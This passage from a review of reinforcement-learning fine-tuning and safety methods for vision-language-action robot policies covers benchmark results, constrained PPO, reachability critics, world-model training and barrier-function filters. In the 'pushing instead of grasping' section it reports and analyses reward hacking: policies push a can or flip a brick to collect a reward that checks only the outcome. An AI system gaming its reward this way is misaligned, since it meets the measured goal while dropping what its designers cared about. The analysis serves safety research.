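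LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects on a table. After imitation learning from one demonstration per task, the model succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time, and GRPO raised this to 96.9 per cent. With all 50 demonstrations per task, imitation alone reached 91.0 per cent, and GRPO raised that to 99.1 per cent. On 12 two-arm tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, success rose from 38.3 to 68.8 per cent.

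The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. On five RoboTwin tasks, a model with no task demonstrations had a success rate of zero both before and after training. In a task that required picking up two bottles, GRPO raised the success rate from 1.2 to 4.3 per cent for a model given 100 demonstrations, and from 29.7 to 68.3 per cent for one given 1,000. The difference arises partly because groups of eight attempts provide no learning signal when every attempt fails, which happens in about 91 per cent of groups at a success rate of 1.2 per cent but only 6 per cent of groups at 29.7 per cent.

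Li and colleagues then ran policies trained entirely in simulation on two physical arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. Average success rose from 17.5 per cent after imitation to 38.5 per cent after GRPO.

### Pushing instead of grasping

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, it grasps the can, lifts it and sets it down. After training with GRPO, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in a task that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

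The reward checked only where the can ended up, so a successful push earned as much as a successful grasp. The policy probably came to favour pushing because it succeeded more often under the random variation in training, as a slightly misplaced push can still work where a slightly misplaced grasp fails. Li's team had also removed the KL penalty that GRPO normally includes, partly to allow new behaviour.

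Whether the push is a discovery or reward hacking depends on why the demonstrators lifted the can. If the user only wants the can beside the pot, pushing meets the request and avoids the risk of dropping it. The arm that flipped a Lego brick, by contrast, collected the reward for grasping without getting closer to a stack. But if the demonstrators lifted the can to keep it upright, protect the table or clear other objects, the reward omits something they cared about, and the push can score well without achieving it.

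A designer can test for this by adding the missing condition to the task, such as an open, full can or a glass in the can's path. A safe policy should then go back to lifting. Training that rewards only the can's final position does not favor lifting unless a spill or collision also prevents success. Li and colleagues did not run such a test, and they did not try either pushing task on the physical arms, where friction could make pushing less reliable than in the simulator.

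### Gains on flow-based models and new tasks

With Chen's two methods, PPO produced similar gains on the flow-based model π₀:

| Benchmark | Imitation | PPO with Flow-SDE | PPO with Flow-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 57.6% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| ManiSkill | 38.4% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| MetaWorld | 50.8% | 78.1% | 85.8% |
| CALVIN | 57.5% | 61.7% | 59.9% |

The newer π₀.₅ model reached 98.3 per cent success on LIBERO after imitating a few demonstrations and then training with PPO, compared with 96.9 per cent after imitating the full set. PPO can therefore replace many demonstrations when a simulator is available.

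As with DPPO, too little noise made training unstable. In one LIBERO test with π₀, 100 updates raised success from 65.2 to 73.1 per cent at a low noise level, and to 98.1 per cent at four times that level. Longer plans also limited the gain. Success rose from 72.6 to 89.2 per cent with 20 movements per plan, and from 70.5 to 95.5 per cent with 10. A long plan gives PPO fewer decisions to learn from and makes it harder to tell which movement led to the reward.

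The gains carried over to changed scenes in ManiSkill and CALVIN, but not clearly to new tasks in MetaWorld. Chen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly refined movements the model already had. Li and colleagues were more optimistic, because reinforcement learning on nine LIBERO tasks improved success on a tenth task in each of their nine tests, while further imitation learning often reduced it to zero. The two findings are compatible if transfer depends on how much the tasks have in common. Li and colleagues' gains were smallest, at 5 to 15 percentage points, in the group of tasks that shared the fewest objects and movements.

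### Training on physical robots without PPO

Chen and colleagues say they trained only in simulation because online reinforcement learning needs a large amount of data. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, a 2026 review, still calls policy-gradient methods such as PPO the most common choice for fine-tuning VLAs online. The main alternative for physical robots is the method Physical Intelligence introduced with its π\*₀.₆ model in 2025.

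Physical Intelligence avoided PPO because it does not fit flow-based models well and is hard to use efficiently on real robots. PPO needs fresh data for every update, and a physical robot cannot be copied 1,000 times to collect it.

RECAP, the method used to train π\*₀.₆, uses advantage conditioning. A separate model estimates how well the task is going at each point in the recorded data, and RECAP uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected. The VLA then learns by ordinary imitation, with the label as an extra input. During deployment, the label is always set to "better". The training data can include demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts, as well as attempts by older versions of the policy.

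Suppose that a robot has grasped a bottle by the neck in half of its recorded attempts and by the body in the other half. Neck grasps turned out better than expected 60 per cent of the time, and body grasps 20 per cent. For a model that has learned the data well, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{neck}\mid\text{better}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6 + 0.5\times 0.2} = 0.75 .$$

Asking for a "better" action therefore raises the share of neck grasps from 50 to 75 per cent, without a probability ratio or clipping. Physical Intelligence reports that the full method more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

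Advantage conditioning does not add safety to the criteria for judging which actions are better. If the advantage estimate depends only on finishing the task, a rough but successful grasp gets the same favourable label as a gentle one.

### When a success is unsafe

Success rates cannot show such differences, so *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what robots did while completing tasks. The study left the tasks in two existing benchmarks unchanged and added safety limits to the recorded simulations. A run counts as an unsafe success if the robot completes the task but breaks at least one limit that applies to it.

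The limits fall into eight groups. Three cap contact forces at 200 N. The other five forbid moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, letting it slip by 2 cm, exceeding 87 Nm of joint torque, and letting the arm touch itself. The program drops a limit where the task requires breaking it, so tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack is allowed.

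Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies, including OpenVLA, several π models and NVIDIA's GR00T models. They ran 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks; three were run on both. On LIBERO, 15 policies had success rates above 90 per cent but broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of all runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successes were unsafe. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 81.9 per cent of its runs but broke a limit in nearly half of those successes.

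Two of the LIBERO policies were trained with reinforcement learning. One used Chen's method, and the other, RIPT-VLA, used a method related to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. The table shows them beside related policies trained by imitation.

| Policy | Training | Success | Runs within all limits | Unsafe successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | imitation | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
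| π-RL-130 | reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 76.4% | 20.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | imitation | 97.8% | 80.1% | 18.1% |
| RIPT-VLA | reinforcement learning | 97.1% | 78.2% | 20.0% |

With 800 runs per policy, differences of one or two percentage points in safety could be due to chance. The policies also differ in more than their last training stage. The table therefore gives no good evidence that reinforcement learning made these models less safe, but it does show that they were unsafe despite very high success rates.

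The size of the gap depends on where Fan's team set the limits. They based the 200 N limit on a standard for contact between robots and people, and use it as a rough stand-in for unsafe force on objects. It would be far too loose for delicate assembly. Even the gear policy trained without a force limit would have passed, since its successful runs peaked at 53 N on average. The 5 mm limit is strict enough to count a slight nudge to a nearby object as unsafe. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so the task or the limit may need changing. The ranking of the policies changed little when the team varied the thresholds moderately, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

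Simulated contact forces are also imprecise. In a small test on a physical SO-101 arm, people labelled videos for two kinds of violation, and four of the 26 successes were unsafe. This shows that the problem isn't confined to simulators, but the sample is too small to estimate how common it is.

A reward based only on task success cannot train a policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group complete the task but three shove a glass aside, all eight receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero. Li's filter would discard this group, even though it contains the comparison needed to teach the robot to leave the glass alone.

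Fan and colleagues used such comparisons to train π₀.₅ with DPO. From 1,600 recorded runs, they formed 607 pairs of successful runs that started in the same situation, with only one run in each pair staying within the limits. Averaged over three seeds, the share of runs within the limits rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. DPO had done poorly in Liu's experiment, where the pairs reflected progress on the task. Here the model could already do the task, and each pair isolated a difference in safety. The result covers one group of LIBERO tasks and the same limits used to label the pairs, so it does not show that the robot became gentler in ways the benchmark does not measure. SafeVLA, an earlier method, instead penalises unsafe events during reinforcement learning.

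## Fine-tuning vision-language-action models under safety constraints

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) fine-tunes a household robot's policy to complete tasks while keeping the cost assigned to unsafe events, which is separate from the task reward, within a limit. The method has four stages: defining unsafe events, building scenes that provoke them, training with a Lagrangian version of PPO, and testing the resulting policy under changed conditions.

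### Five kinds of unsafe event

The simulated robot has a wheeled base, an arm and two cameras. It is told to find an object somewhere in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in turn. It chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as driving 20 cm or turning 6 degrees, so PPO can use the action probabilities directly from the network. The starting model, SPOC, learned by imitation in simulation. Its action decoder has only three layers, so SPOC is much smaller than OpenVLA.

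Zhang's team defined five types of unsafe event, and the simulator checks for them at every step:

| Type | What goes wrong | How the simulator detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a tight space | A collision happens where few of the nearby map points are reachable |
| Blind spot | It hits something it saw earlier | The object is out of view but on a list of recently seen objects |
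| Fragile collection | It disturbs items that stand close together | The robot touches an object in a dense cluster and the object's state changes |
| Critical point | It makes a precariously placed object fall | The program nudges every object to find the unstable ones, restores the scene, and checks whether any of them changed state |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches something hazardous | The object is on a list that includes gas canisters and saws |

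Every event has a cost of 1, so bumping a wall counts as much as knocking a knife off a table. When an event unfolds over several steps, the program assigns the cost to the last step, and the cost critic has to learn which earlier movement caused the event. Several of the checks also use information that a physical robot lacks, such as which objects would move if something nudged them, so training on a real robot would need a different cost function.

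For the second stage, the team used 150,000 generated houses and 800,000 object models, with hazards such as narrow corners and crowded surfaces. Training in single rooms without these hazards raised the safety cost in the navigation test from 1.85 to 5.01 and lowered success from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent. Some of this decline probably comes from the lack of practice in moving between rooms, because the experiment removed the other rooms along with the hazards.

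### One budget for all five

In theory, each type of event has its own limit, but in training Zhang and colleagues add the five costs together and use one budget and one multiplier, following the PPO-Lagrangian rule from Safety Gym. A policy can therefore meet the budget by avoiding many wall collisions while still touching dangerous equipment.

The budget is a fifth of the cost reached by FLaRe, a 2024 method that fine-tunes the same starting model with reinforcement learning on task reward alone. This allows 2.3 unsafe events per run for navigation and about 8.7 for finding and fetching an object, so a robot that causes eight unsafe events on every fetching run would satisfy the constraint. The budget sets how much safer the policy must be than FLaRe, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a household would accept.

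The printed training loss also seems to clip the cost on the wrong side. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products because it is maximising reward. Training should reduce cost, so the cautious choice is the larger product, but the formula takes the smaller. Suppose an action has a cost advantage of +1 and an update has raised its probability by 50%. With the team's clip range of 0.1, the unclipped product is 1.5 and the clipped product is 1.1. The formula takes 1.1, which stays constant as the probability changes, so this sample does not push the probability back down. The formula may be a misprint, since the cost did fall below the budget, usually within about the first million of the 15 million navigation steps.

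### Comparison with FLaRe

The table gives success rates, followed by the average number of unsafe events per run. The test houses did not appear in training.

| Policy | Navigation | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
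| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduced cost by 83.58 per cent and raised success by 3.85 per cent compared with FLaRe. The cost reduction is based on the total across the three tasks, which was 62.80 for FLaRe and 10.31 for SafeVLA. The fetch task accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's total, but cost fell by more than 80 per cent on every task. The increase in success is a relative change. Average success rose from 78 to 81 per cent, and with 543 test runs per policy, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the constraint did not reduce success, but only weak evidence that it increased it.

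On the fetch task, training for success alone raised the number of unsafe events from 14.0 to 43.4 per run. Part of the increase may reflect how much more the robot did, since SPOC seldom completed the task. The number fell slightly on the other two tasks, so fine-tuning on task reward does not always make a policy less safe.

In a breakdown by type that seems to come from the navigation task, corners and blind spots made up 96 per cent of FLaRe's cost, and SafeVLA cut them from 11.5 to 1.6 events per run. Events with fragile collections fell from 0.25 to 0.025 per run. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065, although the paper describes a reduction in every category. Over 200 runs, that would be 13 events instead of 4, which is too few to establish a real increase, but a single limit on the summed cost does allow one type of event to increase while others fall.

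Subtracting the safety cost from FLaRe's reward with a fixed weight worked less well. It more than halved the cost in navigation and fetching but also lowered success, and it did not help with pick-up. Because a badly chosen weight could explain this result, Zhang's team also trained with several fixed weights. They report that no weight that met the cost limit matched the adaptive multiplier's success rate. They show this only in a plot, without the variation between training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

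### Changed scenes and impossible tasks

The team then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test houses. Navigation success stayed above 80 per cent, but the cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, over the limit of 2.3 in all four conditions. With new colours, the cost of fetching rose to 15.3, against a limit of 8.7. Even in unchanged scenes, it is unclear whether the fetch policy met that limit, because the paper gives its cost as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another. SafeVLA in the changed scenes was still much safer than FLaRe had been in unchanged ones.

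In another test, Zhang and colleagues used goals and instructions so unfamiliar that every policy failed. FLaRe averaged 71.7 unsafe events, SPOC 14.6 and SafeVLA 2.2. They observed that SafeVLA often moved little once it found no way to proceed. This is sensible behaviour for a household robot, but it means SafeVLA's low count reflects less activity as well as more careful movement.

Another test used new kinds of unsafe behaviour that GPT-4 had proposed from recorded runs, such as getting stuck in doorways. The cost of these behaviours fell from 11.1 under FLaRe to 0.5. However, the original five definitions already covered 95 to 100 per cent of the new violations, so the test provides little evidence about hazards left out of training.

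The only hardware evidence is from a pick-up task on a two-armed robot. Zhang's team report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they provide videos but no success rate or count of violations. They used separate pretrained models to convert camera images into object positions, so the task did not test the image-based policy used in the simulated experiments.

### What an average budget permits

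*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) objects to budgets on average cost because a policy can meet one and still have rare, serious violations. For example, over 100 runs, a policy could meet a budget averaging two collisions per run with no collisions in 98 runs and 100 in each of the other two.

They also argue that a penalty applied everywhere makes policies too cautious. Suppose the multiplier is 2 and the robot is in an empty hallway. Driving faster has a reward advantage of 0.3, but the cost critic, trained on data in which fast robots hit things elsewhere, gives it a cost advantage of 0.2. The combined advantage is 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, so training slows the robot down even though there is nothing to hit.

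ShieldVLA instead uses a reachability critic, which estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. The safety margin ℓ is positive while the robot satisfies the safety constraint and negative while it violates it. A robot driving toward a wall at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop. At 0.4 m from the wall, ℓ is still positive, but no action can prevent the collision, so the critic's value should already be negative.

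The critic learns from recorded steps, using the target

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\,\min\big\{\ell(o),\ Q(o',a')\big\},$$

where *o* is the current observation and *o*′ and *a*′ are the next observation and action. An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs. The minimum here keeps the worst margin ahead, so a long safe stretch cannot compensate for a later crash.

The discount factor γ limits how early the warning comes. Suppose a collision is unavoidable in *n* steps, and the margin is 1 until the collision and −1 when it happens. The value now is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, it turns negative 68 steps before the collision. With the 0.95 that Tayal and Nambi use for a small wheeled robot, it turns negative 13 steps before, or 1.3 seconds. That is enough for a slow robot that can stop quickly, but a heavier machine would need a longer warning.

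In theory, the critic's estimates are based on the best possible future actions. For continuous actions, the training target uses the current policy's next action instead, so early in training, when the policy is still poor, the critic may score recoverable situations as unrecoverable.

### Switching between reward and recovery

At each update, the critic estimates the value of the policy's average action. If that value is above a small threshold, PPO trains on task reward alone. In the empty hallway, the robot would therefore learn from the full advantage of 0.3. If the value is at or below the threshold, the update ignores task reward and shifts the action in whichever direction raises the critic's value.

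ShieldVLA still partly relies on the average budget. A coefficient β sets the strength of the recovery update and rises when the average cost exceeds a limit, much like a Lagrange multiplier, but it acts only in states that the critic classifies as unsafe.

Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, two from SafeVLA's benchmark, Safety-CHORES. They counted an attempt as successful only if it reached the goal without any violations, so SafeVLA's success rates are lower than in its own paper.

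| Environment | SafeVLA: success / cost | ShieldVLA: success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steered car seen from above | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot, indoor driving | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

These figures match the claimed gain in success of 0.13, or 13 percentage points, but not quite the claimed 57 per cent reduction in cost. Averaging the five reductions gives 47 per cent, and pooling the costs gives 55 per cent. ShieldVLA's results were similar across three training seeds, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points in success. The gap in navigation cost is the least certain, at 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.23.

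These results don't directly test the objection about rare, serious violations. The success rate counts runs without any violation, but the paper gives no figures for the worst runs. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA had no run with a cost above 10 in a test where FLaRe's worst run was about 35 times as bad as SafeVLA's. There is therefore little evidence that a budget on average cost left SafeVLA with disastrous runs, though there is fairly good evidence that ShieldVLA reaches more goals without violations.

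In one ablation on the TurtleBot, Tayal and Nambi removed the switching and used the reachability critic as an ordinary adaptive penalty in every state. The policy had a cost of 7.8 and a success rate of 33 per cent. SafeVLA had about the same success rate at nearly twice the cost, so the new critic and its training signal seem to account for most of the added safety. Adding switching raised the success rate to 54 per cent and lowered the cost only a little further, which fits the argument about timidity.

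### Safety scores from another model

The critic needs a margin for every camera image, but the robots have no sensor that measures one. ShieldVLA gets it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that answers questions about pictures. For the TurtleBot, the model rates five things from 0 to 1, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The program adds up the ratings with fixed weights, then calibrates the total against one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened. The robot does not need the scoring model after training.

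The scores are poor. Given one frame from an unsafe Safety-CHORES run and one from a safe run, the model rates the frame from the unsafe run as more dangerous 55 per cent of the time, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The test is somewhat unfair because most frames in an unsafe run show nothing dangerous. The prompt is also flawed. It includes a statement that the simulator has already detected a violation, which is false for most frames, and a question about whether the robot hit something that had left its view, which a single image cannot show.

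It is uncertain how much the policy gains from these scores. Tayal and Nambi replaced them with a plain collision signal:

| Environment | Model's scores: success / cost | Collision signal: success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | 54% / 6.9 | 31% / 2.8 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 68% / 1.44 | 65% / 1.60 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 49% / 5.50 | 60% / 7.14 |
| Franka arm | 45% / 3.5 | 25% / 1.2 |

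The scores clearly raised success on the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, but also increased violations. On both Safety-CHORES tasks, the version with the collision signal still had higher success and lower cost than SafeVLA, so ShieldVLA's lead on those tasks does not depend on the scoring model. A smaller model whose scores were at or near chance produced a TurtleBot policy about as good as the larger model's, with 56 per cent success and a cost of 7.6.

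### Lower cost without early warning

Such scores are appealing because an image may reveal a hazard before the collision. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether this happens by adding scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to PPO-Lagrangian. Images that matched descriptions of good driving earned a reward bonus, and the average match with descriptions of danger adjusted the Lagrange multiplier. The policies were small networks for simulated vehicles, not VLAs.

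With CLIP, the share of catastrophic runs (those with a cost above four times the budget) fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the driving simulator's hardest setting. It barely changed in the middle setting and rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from inactivity, because 28.6 per cent of runs there had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2 per cent without CLIP.

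Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores gave early warning of collisions on a simulated racetrack by comparing scores from the 1 to 40 steps before a collision with scores at other times. None of the scores rose before collisions, and on average they were lower. The danger score could hardly have helped the multiplier in any case, because it changed the update by only about 0.001 cost units, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15. Averaging over a whole batch of driving also discards the order of events, so the update could not have used the timing of even a perfect warning.

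ShieldVLA avoids that last problem because its critic receives a score for each step. It also uses a newer model and more specific questions, so the racetrack result may not apply to it. The ShieldVLA test that came closest to measuring early warning used 160 selected TurtleBot positions, and the best version of the scores ranked danger before contact correctly about 61 per cent of the time. A reachability critic can also learn to anticipate danger from collisions alone, by passing the low margins at collisions back to earlier states. This may be why the plain collision signal worked as well as it did.

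None of the 1,000 test runs on the racetrack completed the first stage of the route, and cost rose almost in proportion to distance travelled. A low cost there is weak evidence of safe control, as with Doggo in Safety Gym.

### Practising in generated video

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a given series of movements. The VLA proposes eight movements at a time, and the world model generates the resulting video. A classifier detects from the frames whether the task is succeeding. Another network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, using the world model's internal state and the proposed movements. Both learn from examples instead of hand-written collision rules. The team used 1,500 simulated recordings for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions.

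Training uses GRPO with a multiplier. The program generates 16 attempts from the same starting scene and normalises their rewards and costs separately. It then gives each attempt the advantage

$$A = A_r - \eta A_c ,$$

where η is the multiplier. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, so a long uneventful stretch cannot hide a dangerous moment.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. All policies started from the same OpenVLA-OFT model. The table gives results for obstacles close to the target object, the setting used in training.

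| Method | Success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

About a quarter of successful runs involved a collision under imitation learning and ordinary PPO, compared with 17 per cent under both SafeVLA and SafeDojo. SafeDojo therefore leads SafeVLA because it finishes more tasks. When the obstacles were moved into the robot's path, a setting absent from training, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 49.62 per cent of runs and SafeVLA in 49.50 per cent, a difference of one run in 800.

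The starting value of the multiplier η still needed tuning. On one task, collision-free success was 38 per cent when η started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. When the cost is 0.1 away from its budget, each update changes η by 0.005, or 0.1 over 20 updates, so the starting value acts almost like a fixed penalty. Keeping η fixed at 0.3 gave 46 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when it could adapt, which is no real evidence that adapting η helps.

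On a physical Franka robot, SafeDojo averaged a 76 per cent success rate and a 70 per cent collision-free rate over five tasks, the best results of any method tested. The team advise caution because they ran few trials. Training needed no unsafe data from the physical robot, a practical advantage over learning from real collisions. However, the cost records contact but not its force. The policy may also learn movements whose danger the world model underestimates, because training rewards a low predicted cost.

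### Filters that correct each command

All the trained policies above still had collisions, which a runtime filter tries to prevent by correcting the VLA's commands. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter, named AEGIS, around a control barrier function. This is a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe, here the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. At each step, the filter solves

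$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where *u* is the corrected command and $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes. If α(*h*) = 2*h*, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the gripper may approach at 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away but at only 0.04 m/s from 2 cm. If the VLA commands 0.15 m/s towards the obstacle at 2 cm, the filter slows the approach to 0.04 m/s and leaves any sideways motion alone. A safe command passes through unchanged.

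The filter guarantees at each step that the gripper will not touch a single specified obstacle, provided that the robot starts in a safe position and the filter's model of the scene is accurate. It works on an existing model without retraining, and an engineer can change the permitted distance at any time.

A vision-language model processes the instruction and identifies the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds it in the image, and two calibrated depth cameras supply points on its surface. The program then fits an ellipsoid around those points and another around the gripper. If the model identifies the wrong object, the filter guards against collisions with that object instead of the actual obstacle. The guarantee does not cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle.

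Cleaning up the camera data can also undermine the proof, which assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre. On a bottle, those could include the neck, and the ellipsoid would then not enclose it.

Hu and colleagues report that adding AEGIS to π₀.₅ improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50 per cent and task success by nearly 10 per cent. In *SafeDojo*, adding the same filter to OpenVLA-OFT lowered success from 52.1 to 32.4 per cent, and success without collision from 39.0 to 28.5 per cent. The base model may explain the difference, since some models probably recover better than others after a filter pushes them off course. A policy trained on collision-free demonstrations may be unable to continue the task from there. The SafeDojo team also had less reason than Hu's to tune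 AEGIS.

Tayal and Nambi found a similar trade-off with VisionCBF, another barrier-function method. On Safety-CHORES navigation, its cost was lower than ShieldVLA's (1.22 compared with 1.44), but so was its success rate (24 per cent compared with 68). A filter can block an unsafe movement without supplying one that helps complete the task. If the filter were active during fine-tuning, the policy could learn to continue from the positions where the filter leaves it, but both comparisons use filters only as an alternative to safety training.
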